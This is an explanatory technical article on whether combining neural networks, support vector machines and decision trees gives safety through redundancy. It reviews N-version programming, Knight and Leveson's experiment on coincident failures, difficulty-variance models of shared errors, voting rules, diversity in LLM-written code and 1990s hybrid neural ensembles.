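# Combining neural networks, support vector machines and decision trees as a safety redundancy

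## What the strategy is and why different techniques might fail differently

Redundancy means giving a system more components than its task needs, so that it keeps working, or at least detects the problem, when one of them fails. A redundant machine learning system runs several models on every input and compares or combines their outputs. One form of the strategy uses different kinds of models for the same task, typically a neural network, a support vector machine and a decision tree or random forest. Each model is called a variant, and the difference between their learning methods is called technique diversity. Designers hope that variants that learn differently will rarely be wrong on the same input.

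Copies of one trained model cannot provide this protection. Once trained, a typical classifier always produces the same output for the same input. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, ran one image through a handwritten-digit recognition network 10,000 times and got the same result every time. Two copies of such a network disagree only when something outside the model goes wrong, such as radiation flipping a bit in one of the chips. If the network misclassifies an image, both copies make the same error, so comparing their outputs does not reveal it.

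Ordinary software has the same weakness. deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, cite the Space Shuttle, where four flight computers ran the same program, so one design bug could affect all four. A fifth computer carried independently written software as a backup. Engineers call the practice of writing several programs for one job multiversion or N-version programming, and the machine-learning counterpart is N-version machine learning. In the basic arrangement described in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025), three models classify an image independently and a majority vote settles the result. Technique is only one possible source of difference. *N-version Machine Learning System*, a project page from the University of Tsukuba's Laboratory for System Dependability, also lists different training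 data, parameters and inputs, such as pictures from two cameras at different angles.

### How each technique learns

All of these techniques learn from examples whose correct class is known. If each example has two measured features, it can be plotted as a point on a plane, and a classifier divides the plane into regions, one or more for each class. The techniques differ in how they draw the boundaries between these regions.

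A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, each normally about one feature. The training algorithm tries many thresholds, keeps the one that makes the two resulting groups as uniform as possible, and repeats the procedure inside each group. Boston University's *Decision Tree and Random Forest Regression*, a course page, illustrates this with monthly temperatures. One question separates July to September from October to December, and the tree then predicts 81°F for every month in the earlier group and 48°F for every month in the later one. These final groups are the leaves. In classification, a leaf usually returns the commonest class among its training examples. Since each question concerns a single feature, the borders run parallel to the axes, and a diagonal border comes out as a staircase. (There are also "oblique" trees, whose questions combine several features and so cut at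 a slant.)

Decision trees are unstable, in that small variations in the data can produce a completely different tree, according to *Decision Trees* in the guide to the Python library scikit-learn. A random forest uses this instability to build varied trees. For each tree, the algorithm draws n examples with replacement from the n training examples, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It also randomly restricts which features the tree can use. The forest then takes a vote of the trees, or an average when the output is a number, and the combined output changes in smaller steps than a single tree's. A forest is therefore already a collection of models, but they all use the same technique.

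A support vector machine looks directly for a border. Given two classes, it seeks the one that leaves the widest margin between them, with a penalty for examples that end up inside the margin or on the wrong side. Only some of the training examples, the support vectors, determine the result. To draw curved borders, the machine uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016), in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition*, give the decision rule as

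f(x) = sign( Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b )

Here xᵢ is a training example, yᵢ is its class (+1 or −1), αᵢ is a weight found in training (zero for every example that is not a support vector), and b is a constant. The most common kernel, the radial one, is K(xᵢ, x) = exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²). It equals 1 when x coincides with xᵢ and falls towards 0 as x moves away. Each support vector therefore shifts the classification of nearby points towards its own class, and the borders between classes are smooth curves.

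A neural network passes the input through layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error on the examples. Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into regions and applies one linear formula in each, so its borders are made of flat pieces that can lie at any angle. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted the curve x² with small networks that could bend at most twelve times. Going from 5 training points to 150 cut the error from 0.399 to 0.052, mostly through better placement of the bends, since the number in use rose only from 10 to 12.

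A decision tree's staircase, a support vector machine's smooth curve and a neural network's chain of flat pieces will differ from the true border in different places. This is some reason to expect the three to make different mistakes on inputs near a border, but it is no reason to expect different mistakes on an image too blurred to read or an example with a wrong label.

### Far from the training data

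The techniques differ most outside the training range. Suppose three variants learn to estimate x² from examples with x between −3 and 3, and the system then receives x = 6, where the true value is 36.

- The tree sends 6 to its outermost leaf and repeats what it learned near x = 3, a value somewhat below 9.
- The support vector machine, in its version for numerical outputs, has a radial kernel. If 6 is far from every support vector on the kernel's scale, the sum is close to zero and only the constant b remains.
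- The ReLU network extends its last straight piece. The slope of x² near 3 is about 6, so the network follows roughly 6x − 9 and answers 27.

Suppose the system raises an alarm whenever the estimate exceeds 20. The network is right and the tree is wrong. If b is below 20, the support vector machine is wrong too, and a majority vote discards the only correct answer. If the alarm is set at 30, all three variants miss it. Different behaviour therefore helps only if enough variants still make the right decision.

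The mechanisms are well established. A forest's numerical prediction is a weighted average of training values, so it can never leave their range, as *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) explains. For the support vector machine, Mendes Júnior and colleagues proved that the classification far from the support vectors tends to the sign of the bias term b, which depends on the training data, so every sufficiently remote input receives the same class. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that, under idealised training conditions, the predictions of a two-layer ReLU network approach a straight line along any direction from the origin. In their experiments this happened almost immediately outside the training range, and a linear fit explained more than 99% of the variation in the network's predictions.

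A ReLU network's straight-line extrapolation is sometimes correct. Xu and colleagues showed that such a network can extrapolate a linear relationship if the training data cover all directions, and Rocha and colleagues give the example of |x|, which it can extrapolate with essentially no error. A decision tree would still return its value from the edge of the training data. Technique diversity is useful here because the shape of the problem suits one variant and not another.

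Evidence from ships' fuel use is more mixed. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026) trained models on one type of ship and used them to predict the fuel consumption of another, with different speeds, hulls and engines. On dry bulk ships, tree-based models overestimated consumption while a group of flexible linear models underestimated it. On container ships, both underestimated it. A developer could not have predicted from the models' design whether their errors would be in the same direction.

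Confidence scores are a poor substitute for a correct second opinion. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, under a mild condition, ReLU classifiers become arbitrarily confident as an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction. Trees have a related problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski, 2026) describes the constant values in their leaves as often overconfident when conditions change.

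The three techniques do not correspond neatly to three behaviours, for two reasons. First, neural networks can behave differently from one another. When Rocha and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a sigmoid, a function that levels off at both ends, the network fitted to x² flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Second, and more important for cameras, pixel values have fixed limits, so an image cannot move infinitely far away, and Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not apply to images directly. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on eight datasets of images and text and found that predictions often drifted towards a constant as inputs became less familiar. The constant was close to the best guess a model could make without looking at the input, which for a classifier means the class frequencies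 in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals inside the network, so its built-in constants dominated the output. Adversarial inputs, which someone has altered on purpose to mislead a model, were an exception. On images, a network may therefore behave much more like a support vector machine falling back on b than the x² example suggests, and the same training set determines the default output of both.

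### Shared errors and voting rules

Judging how well a set of variants works as a safeguard requires looking at their errors together. The error set of a variant is the set of inputs on which it is wrong. A coincident failure occurs when two or more variants are wrong on the same input, whether or not they give the same wrong answer. Failures are independent if the chance that two variants are both wrong equals the product of their separate error rates. Error sets can overlap even when failures are independent. For example, two independent variants that each err on 3% of inputs would both be wrong on 0.09% of them, or 9 inputs in 10,000.

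How the system uses the variants' outputs matters as much as how much their errors overlap. A majority vote outputs the answer that more than half of the variants give. It hides any minority answer, which helps if that answer is wrong but does harm if it is the only correct one. A unanimity rule outputs an answer only if all variants agree. Disagreement then indicates a possible error, but not which variant made it.

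Take three variants, each wrong on 3% of inputs, in a task with two classes. If failures are independent, the chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.03² × 0.97 = 0.0026, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.03³ = 0.000027. The majority is therefore wrong on about 0.26% of inputs, less than a tenth of the error rate of one variant. If the three error sets are identical, the majority is wrong on 3%, and the two extra variants have achieved nothing. The same arithmetic covers other cases:

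| How the error sets overlap | Majority vote: wrong | Unanimity rule: silent error | Unanimity rule: output withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.26% | 0.003% | 8.7% |
| Identical error sets | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| No overlap | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| Every error shared by exactly two variants | 4.5% | 0% | 4.5% |

A silent error is a wrong output that the system passes on without warning. As the last row shows, three variants with 3% error each can form a majority that is wrong more often than any one of them, because whenever one variant makes a mistake, one other makes the same mistake. With more than two classes, variants can also give different wrong answers, and some of these failures would show up as disagreement.

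The last column shows the drawback of the unanimity rule. Under independent failures, the system withholds an answer on nearly 9% of inputs, and it needs a safe fallback each time. Doran and Reif describe a machine-monitoring system with 12,000 sensors in which the safe action is to switch the machine off, so a needless stop loses only working time. A vehicle in fast traffic has no equally simple safe action.

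deVadoss and Artzt suggest unanimity for extremely sensitive actions and a majority for routine ones, but the right rule also depends on what the variants are voting about. Requiring unanimity before a vehicle *proceeds* is cautious. Requiring it before the vehicle *reports a hazard* is the opposite, since one variant that misses a pedestrian can then suppress the warning. In one of their own examples, four modules of a car take an object for a harmless plastic bag, a fifth takes it for a person, and the car drives on. The example stipulates that the object is a bag. On the road, the voter would see the same four-to-one split if it were a person.

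### Average accuracy and safety

Machine learning systems often combine models, but mostly to improve average accuracy rather than safety. These ensembles normally give an answer every time. *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (2026) describes a typical example, in which three language models of different designs judge how well products match searches. If two agree, their answer is used. If all three disagree, the system still picks the class with the highest average confidence. That is reasonable for product search, but in a safety system, three different answers would be the clearest available sign that something is wrong.

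Doran and Reif's experiments allow a direct comparison of the two aims. They tested two variants of a digit-recognising network, which differed in numerical precision, on 10,000 images. Alone, the networks misread 42 and 49 images. When the experimenters added the two networks' scores and took the highest total, the combination misread only 37, but it gave no warning on any of them. When they required the networks to agree, the system was right on 9,933 images, wrong on 21 and undecided on 46. The agreement rule is worse by average accuracy, since it gives fewer right answers, but it leaves fewer silent errors (21 against 37), which are what a safety engineer would care about.

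These figures also imply that both networks were wrong on 24 images, giving the same wrong digit on 21 and different digits on 3. If the networks had failed independently, about 0.2 such images would be expected. The actual overlap was more than a hundred times larger, though considerable overlap is to be expected from two such similar networks. Whether a network, a support vector machine and a random forest overlap less has to be tested. For images of the digit 0, for example, the Laboratory for System Dependability reports that none of the three could correctly classify 2 of the 980.

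A system may be highly reliable after voting because its variants were already good, not because voting helped. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which deals with programs written by language models, therefore adds a measure called redundancy effectiveness, the share of the reliability gain expected under independent failures that voting achieves. In the 3% example, voting would reduce the error rate from 3% to 0.26% if failures were independent, a gain of 2.74 percentage points. If the majority actually errs in 1.63% of cases, the gain is 1.37 points and redundancy effectiveness is 50%.

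### The proposal to use Byzantine fault tolerance

deVadoss and Artzt give a current statement of the whole idea. Their starting point is Byzantine fault tolerance, a branch of distributed computing that deals with components which may behave in any way at all, including sending contradictory messages to different partners. The classical result is that a system of N components can tolerate f faulty ones if N is at least 3f + 1. Tolerating one faulty component takes four, and a decision stands once three of them agree on it. deVadoss and Artzt propose to treat AI models as the components, so that healthy models outvote one that is defective, compromised or deceptive.

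DeVadoss and Artzt recommend N-version programming because identical models could all fail in the same way. Their example is a decision tree, a neural network and a rule-based system trained or written for the same task. That is three models, one fewer than the formula requires. Having four protects against components that send conflicting information to different partners. If every model sends its output to a single trusted voter, two out of three are enough to outvote one fault, and deVadoss and Artzt mention this as a faster option.

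The more serious difficulty is that the models' errors may not be independent. The theory allows a faulty component to do anything, but it allows at most f components to be faulty at once. deVadoss and Artzt note that it also assumes faults are independent, and that the guarantee is void if one flaw can flip more than f modules. Physical separation makes that assumption fairly plausible for hardware failures and break-ins. But a learned model can misread a foggy image without having broken down, and the same fog affects the input to every other variant. With four models and f = 1, a single image that misleads two of them voids the guarantee. The protocol also can't correct a bias that all the models share, and deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that such models could consistently agree on a bad decision.

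They recommend diverse designs as an engineering measure to guard against common failures, but they report no experiment showing how independent the failures would be. A consensus protocol cannot make failures independent, since it only counts the votes it receives. Decades earlier, developers of multiversion software had also assumed that diverse designs would fail independently, and researchers tested that assumption directly.

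## Twenty-seven versions of one program: the test of independent failures

Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen proposed N-version programming in 1977. In their scheme, several programmers or teams separately write programs from one specification, and a voter compares the outputs. Brian Randell had already concluded in 1975 that software needs "redundancy of design" rather than simple copies (quoted in De Florio, *Application-level Fault-Tolerance Protocols*, 2016).

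Engineers hoped that programmers who worked separately would make different mistakes, so that their programs would fail independently. They proposed considerable savings based on this assumption. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, cite proposals to test two versions against each other without working out the correct answers by hand, and to accept less reliable versions because voting would compensate for the lower reliability. Someone even suggested buying the programs by mail order from hobbyists.

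Some real systems already relied on pairs of programs. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Around Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways turned signals red when its two programs disagreed. But no experiment had conclusively tested the assumption that such programs fail independently.

### The experiment

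John Knight, at the University of Virginia, and Nancy Leveson, at the University of California, Irvine, designed their experiment to test whether versions of one program fail independently. They chose a simple anti-missile system that originally came from an aerospace company. The program receives up to 100 radar reflections, represented as points in a two-dimensional plane, and checks fifteen conditions, such as whether a group of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. It uses the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor.

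Twenty-seven students each wrote a version in Pascal, nine at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine. Of the 26 who returned a questionnaire, 14 were studying for a bachelor's degree, eight for a master's and four for a doctorate. Most had only a few months of work experience, but three had between two and five years and two had more than five. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and answered questions about the specification by email to avoid giving hints in conversation. Each student received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs. Each finished program then had to pass a different set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

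Between May and September 1984, the experimenters ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs. For each input, a version had to produce the launch decision and 240 intermediate results, each true or false. They compared these with the output of a 28th program, the "gold" version, which had already gone through several million tests in an earlier project. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from the gold version's, or if it stopped with an error.

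The individual versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. Yet two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. Exactly two versions failed on 551 of these inputs, and eight versions failed on 2 of them.

Some coincident failures would occur even under independence. If the versions' failure rates are p₁ to p₂₇, the chance that no version fails on an input is

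P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

and the chance that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ × [ p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇) ]

The remaining probability, 1 − P₀ − P₁, is the chance that at least two versions fail. With the measured failure rates, this predicts about 127 inputs in a million, and the observed number was roughly ten times that. Knight and Leveson calculated that the result lay 100.51 standard deviations above the prediction, far more than the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

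The overlap varied greatly from pair to pair. Each pair below combines a Virginia version with an Irvine version. The expected number for each pair is the product of its two versions' failure rates, multiplied by a million inputs.

| Pair (Virginia, Irvine) | Failures of each | Joint failures expected | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 12 | 71 and 427 | 0.03 | 71 |
| 3 and 25 | 2,297 and 97 | 0.2 | 94 |
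| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 2 | 325 |
| 3 and 22 | 2,297 and 9,656 | 22 | 52 |
| 3 and 24 | 2,297 and 260 | 0.6 | 0 |

Versions 12 and 14, both Irvine programs, failed on every input that version 7 failed on. A majority vote among the three would therefore fail on at least 71 inputs, no better than version 7 alone. A common course or classroom cannot explain these shared failures, because the programs came from two universities thousands of miles apart. Versions 3 and 24 never failed on the same input.

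Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, about half of which involved two or more versions. Some came from gaps in the programmers' knowledge. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by computing the angle they form, which is 0° or 180° if they do. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Because the surrounding code differed, the mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, but the first version failed every time the second did. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision that the program used.

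Voting still helped. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that majority votes among three of the versions were on average an order of magnitude more reliable than single versions, although some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions. According to the published counts, the average version failed on about 702 inputs per million, and at least two versions in a group of three failed together on about 37. If failures had been independent, the second figure would have been about 1. A designer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the voting system's failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

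### The dispute

Avizienis and several of his former students at UCLA rejected the experiment as a test of their method. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), quote the objections and answer them one by one. The two sides disagreed partly about what Avizienis had claimed for N-version programming. His "fundamental conjecture" was that separate programming efforts would give a low probability of similar errors, but he had not said how low. Knight and Leveson tested statistical independence because it has an exact definition and because some practitioners assumed it in their calculations.

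The critics mainly argued that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults. They called the programming casual and the 200 acceptance tests inadequate, and considered the problem too small to allow much diversity. They also pointed to a later UCLA experiment, in which programmers wrote six versions of a flight-control program in six languages. The experimenters removed 82 faults from these versions before acceptance and found only one pair of identical faults.

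Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults does not test independence. Different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input, and this had happened often in their own data. The UCLA researchers had published no failure rates for the six versions, so nobody could tell how often they failed together. The figures also did not support the charge that Knight and Leveson's programs were of poor quality. Their versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, against 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though the UCLA inputs may have been unusually difficult. Knight and Leveson had also left their students more room to write diverse programs, because they specified only what the program should do, while the 64-page specification of the six-language experiment prescribed algorithms and intermediate values.

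A NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities was better evidence than any of these arguments. Its development method closely resembled UCLA's, and one of the critics, John Kelly, was on the research team. After testing the programs on 921,000 simulated inputs, the researchers also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed whenever a majority of versions failed, even if their wrong outputs differed. Another critic, Mark Joseph, argued that the system gives a wrong result only if the wrong outputs match, since differing outputs alert the voter. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no result has not done its job. Either position can be right, depending on the application. A railway signal can turn red when the versions disagree, but an interceptor has failed if a disagreement keeps it on the ground.

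Knight and Leveson, who had tested one small program, claimed less than their critics supposed. They objected to relying on N-version programming for the extremely low failure rates that civil aviation requires, in practice at most one failure in a billion hours of operation, but they did not conclude that the method was useless. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at such rates.

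### Why separate development does not give independent failures

Knight and Leveson asked their programmers which parts of the problem had been hardest, and the answers were surprisingly similar. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already shown mathematically how uneven difficulty leads to coincident failures, even when the programmers have no contact.

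Their model starts from a large population of programmers who could have written the program. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of these programmers whose version would fail on it. This is the difficulty function. Developing two versions independently means drawing two programmers at random, so that the choice of one has no influence on the choice of the other. For a given input, the chance that both versions fail is therefore θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that the system will receive gives

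P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average over inputs, and Var(θ) is the variance of θ, the average squared distance from its mean. The second step rearranges the definition of variance. A single version fails with probability E[θ], so if failures were independent, two versions would both fail with probability E[θ]². The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs that occur in use are equally difficult. Otherwise, separately developed versions will on average fail together more often than independence predicts.

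Suppose that θ is 0.01 on 90% of inputs and 0.21 on the other 10%. The average failure rate is

E[θ] = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.21 = 0.03

and the chance of a joint failure is

E[θ²] = 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.21² = 0.0045

Independence would give 0.03² = 0.0009. The two versions fail together five times as often, and the difference of 0.0036 is the variance.

The reason is that one version's failure is evidence about the input. Before any version has failed, the chance that an input is hard is 10%. Once one has failed, that chance rises to 70% (0.021 out of 0.03), and the chance that a second version fails rises from 3% to 15%. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of a computer-controlled aircraft. It is harder to program a correct response to a landing in severe wind shear than to level flight in perfect weather. If one version mishandles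 the landing, there is reason to worry that the other will too, even if the two teams had no contact.

The effect also applies to majority voting. On an input of difficulty θ, at least two of three versions fail with probability 3θ² − 2θ³. In the example, this probability averages 1.16% over all inputs. Voting therefore improves on the 3% error rate of a single version, but by much less than it would if failures were independent, in which case the majority would be wrong on 0.26% of inputs.

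Making the individual versions more reliable does not remove the problem, because the variance can be large compared with the square of a small mean. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a case with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000. On almost 99% of the inputs, no programmer in the population fails, and even on the hardest inputs only 10% do. Bringing the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion would take five versions if they failed independently, but it takes seventeen under the model.

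On some inputs, extra versions can make failure more likely. If 60% of programmers would fail on an input, a single version fails with probability 60% and a majority of three with probability 65%. This probability approaches 100% as the number of versions grows. If such inputs make up 1% of use, they cause a single version to fail on 0.6% of all inputs and a majority of many versions to fail on nearly 1%.

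The formula describes an average over all the pairs that a development process might produce. A particular pair can do better, as versions 3 and 24 did in Knight and Leveson's experiment, or much worse. Developers also can't normally measure θ, since they would need many separately written versions to estimate it for even one input. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that developers can't find the reliability of a two-version system by multiplying the failure rates of its parts, and have to measure the system itself.

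### Two development methods

So far, both versions have come from the same development process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that come from different processes. A project might, for example, impose a different programming language and a different testing regime on each team. The two methods, A and B, then have separate difficulty functions, θA and θB. On a given input, a version from each will both fail with probability θA(x) × θB(x), and the average over inputs is

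P(both fail) = E[θA θB] = E[θA] E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if inputs that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so versions from two methods can fail together less often than independent ones.

Take method A from the earlier example, with its hard 10% of inputs, and suppose that B has the same two levels of difficulty but finds a different 10% hard. On A's hard inputs, the chance of a joint failure is 0.21 × 0.01 = 0.0021, and it is the same on B's. On the remaining 80% it is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The average is 0.1 × 0.0021 + 0.1 × 0.0021 + 0.8 × 0.0001 = 0.0005, a little over half of the 0.0009 expected under independence. The result changes quickly once the methods have some hard inputs in common:

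| Inputs that are hard for both methods | Joint failure | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0005 | −0.0004 |
| 1% of all inputs | 0.0009 | 0 |
| 5% of all inputs | 0.0025 | +0.0016 |
| 10% of all inputs (the same hard inputs) | 0.0045 | +0.0036 |

The methods fail together as often as independent methods would if the hard inputs they share make up 1% of all inputs, or a tenth of the inputs each finds hard. With any more overlap, they fail together more often than that. Keeping the overlap so small is difficult because a garbled or ambiguous input is likely to be hard for any method.

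Mixing methods also has a weaker advantage that does not depend on the sign of the covariance. Because (θA − θB)² is never negative, E[θA θB] is never larger than the average of E[θA²] and E[θB²]. A mixed pair therefore fails together no more often than the average of a pair made with A and a pair made with B. If B is much less accurate than A, however, two A versions may be safer than a mixed pair. If θA is 0.01 on every input and θB is 0.10, two A versions fail together on 0.01% of inputs, while a mixed pair does so on 0.1%. For majority votes among three versions, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing the best methods without relying on conditions that nobody can verify in practice.

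The same algebra applies if A and B are learning techniques and trained models replace the programs. The theoretical case for combining a neural network with a support vector machine or a decision tree is that the models can fail together less often than independent models would, if the inputs that are hard for one technique are easy for the other. But the theory does not determine the sign of the covariance for any real pair of techniques, so developers have to measure it on the kind of inputs the system will receive.

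### Programs written by language models

Developers long used N-version programming mostly for safety-critical work because N versions cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes a revival of interest now that large language models can write programs cheaply. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, published in July 2026 by Rodrigo Pato Nogueira and colleagues, examines whether such programs fail independently.

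The researchers gave 224 problems from programming contests to twelve language models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-v3.2. For each problem, every model wrote five programs for each combination of five programming languages and three prompt styles. The researchers discarded the programs that failed at least one of three basic tests, about 41% of the total, much as Knight and Leveson had required their students' programs to pass an acceptance test. They ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem and an average of about 21 edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size.

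If two programs fail Fᵢ and Fⱼ of T tests independently, they are expected to share Fᵢ × Fⱼ / T failures. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more than this on the ordinary tests, and about 72% did on the edge cases. Failures overlapped more between two programs written by the same model than between two written by different models, while varying the prompt made almost no difference.

Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts some of this overlap. The formula Fᵢ × Fⱼ / T treats all tests as equally difficult, but Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty varies. They separated ordinary tests from edge cases to reduce the problem, though difficulty can still vary within each group. The figures therefore do not show how much of the overlap comes from hard tests and how much from tendencies the models share.

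An inspection of about 650 faulty programs found shared faults. One problem was to find which values on a grid were connected. Most of the 34 partly correct programs had the same underlying fault, although their 16 different failure patterns suggested diversity. These programs relied on overall quantities such as the size of the grid and ignored how the values were arranged.

The researchers counted a program, or a vote among programs, as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for votes among three and 0.91 for votes among five. They also calculated redundancy effectiveness, which is the gain from voting as a share of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. It was 0.43 with three programs and 0.44 with five.

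The choice of models mattered more than the choice of programming languages or prompts. Votes among three programs by the same model had an effectiveness of 0.27, compared with 0.44 when the programs came from at least two models. The corresponding figures were 0.37 and 0.44 for programming languages, and 0.41 and 0.44 for prompts. The best pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini-2.0-flash, reached 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. Larger differences between the sources of the versions gave more useful diversity, in agreement with Littlewood and Miller's theory, but still far less than independence would.

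High effectiveness did not guarantee the most reliable system. The most reliable combination, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, scored 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98. A developer should therefore compare a vote with both the best single variant and the average one. These numbers may not hold for other models or tasks. The researchers did not test the largest available models, and they excluded problems that almost all programs solved or almost all failed.

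Redundancy effectiveness can also be high when failures are far from independent. In Knight and Leveson's data, voting among three versions cut the average failure rate on single inputs from 702 per million to 37. If the versions had failed independently, voting would have cut it to about 1, so the redundancy effectiveness is about 95%. A safety argument still has to account for the remaining 37 failures per million, more than 30 times as many as independence predicts.

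## Neural networks with decision trees: early hybrid ensembles and the measurement of diversity

Knight and Leveson's result made N-version programming look like poor value, because every extra program cost about as much as the first and the programs still failed together. Neural networks made extra versions much cheaper, because once the training examples exist, a computer can produce a hundred networks with very little human work. In the 1990s, Derek Partridge and William Yates at the University of Exeter and Amanda and Noel Sharkey at the University of Sheffield therefore revived the idea with trained networks in place of programs. They could make far more versions than they needed and keep the ones whose errors overlapped least, which few software projects could afford to do.

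### Selecting networks for diversity

Partridge and Yates (1997), in *Data-Defined Problems and Multiversion Neural-Net Systems*, tried this on letter recognition, using 20,000 distorted images of the letters A to Z, each reduced to 16 numbers that describe its strokes. They trained just over 130 networks. About half were multilayer perceptrons, and the rest were radial basis function networks, whose units respond to an input's distance from a stored point. They used 16,000 of the images to select sets of nine networks from this pool and kept the other 4,000 for the final test.

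To select a set, they needed a number to maximise. One of their choices was coincident failure diversity (CFD), which Partridge had developed with W. J. Krzanowski:

CFD = 1/(1 − p₀) × Σ pᵢ (L − i)/(L − 1), summed from i = 1 to L

Here L is the number of variants, and pᵢ is the share of inputs on which exactly i of them fail. CFD is an average score over the inputs on which at least one variant fails. An input scores 1 if only one variant fails on it, 0 if all of them fail, and something in between otherwise. If no variant ever fails, CFD is defined as 0. Partridge and Yates also selected a set for distinct-failure diversity, which is high when the networks that fail give different wrong letters, and a third set for a combination of the two measures.

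| Nine networks selected for | Average network | Majority vote | Commonest answer | Averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coincident failure diversity | 79.8% | 85.9% | 91.1% | 93.0% |
| Distinct-failure diversity | 69.9% | 81.6% | 89.4% | 93.5% |
| Both combined | 67.0% | 84.5% | 90.9% | 92.9% |

The best single network, which belonged to all three sets, classified 88.6% of the test images correctly. Every majority vote did worse, by 3 to 7 percentage points, although the first set had a CFD of 0.81 on the test images. Selecting for diversity alone had brought in some very weak networks, including one that was right on only 34% of images. CFD also gives partial credit when most of the networks fail on the same input. If five of nine networks fail, the majority vote fails too, but the input still scores 0.5.

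Choosing the most common answer, even when fewer than half of the networks gave it, was more accurate than requiring a majority. In the first set, it raised accuracy from 85.9% to 91.1%. On the extra 5.2% of images, the right letter had the most votes but no letter had a majority, so a majority voter would have withheld its answer. More than a third of the majority voter's failures were therefore visible rather than silent. Averaging the networks' scores was more accurate still, and giving each network a learned weight produced the best result, 94.6%. But a system that averages scores almost always gives an answer, so nearly all its remaining errors are silent.

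### Fault diagnosis in a ship's engine

*Combining diverse neural nets* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 1997) covers a problem closer to safety engineering. It describes networks that diagnose combustion faults in a ship's diesel engine, where an undetected fault can grow until the engine breaks down. Each network used simulated data on cylinder pressure, temperature, or both to classify the fuel injection as too early, too late or correct.

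The researchers trained 243 networks, one for each combination of three kinds of sensor data, nine separate training sets of 150 examples and nine sets of random starting weights. On 314 test examples, the networks averaged just over 98% accuracy with each kind of data. The researchers then compared the networks' errors, using a correlation that is 1 if two networks fail on exactly the same inputs and 0 if their failures are unrelated.

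Changing only the starting weights produced almost no diversity, with correlations between 0.93 and 0.99. Networks trained on different sets of pressure data had correlations from 0.17 to 0.90. When the networks used different kinds of sensor data, three quarters of the correlations were within 0.05 of zero. The highest of these, 0.77, was between networks trained on temperature and networks trained on both temperature and pressure, which shared a sensor.

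Sharkey and Sharkey had expected this. They argued that the training data largely determine what a network learns, so different data should give more diversity than different starting weights, network sizes or learning algorithms. If that also held for methods other than neural networks, combining different techniques would be a weak safeguard whenever all the models learn from the same examples. The engine experiments did not test this because they used only neural networks.

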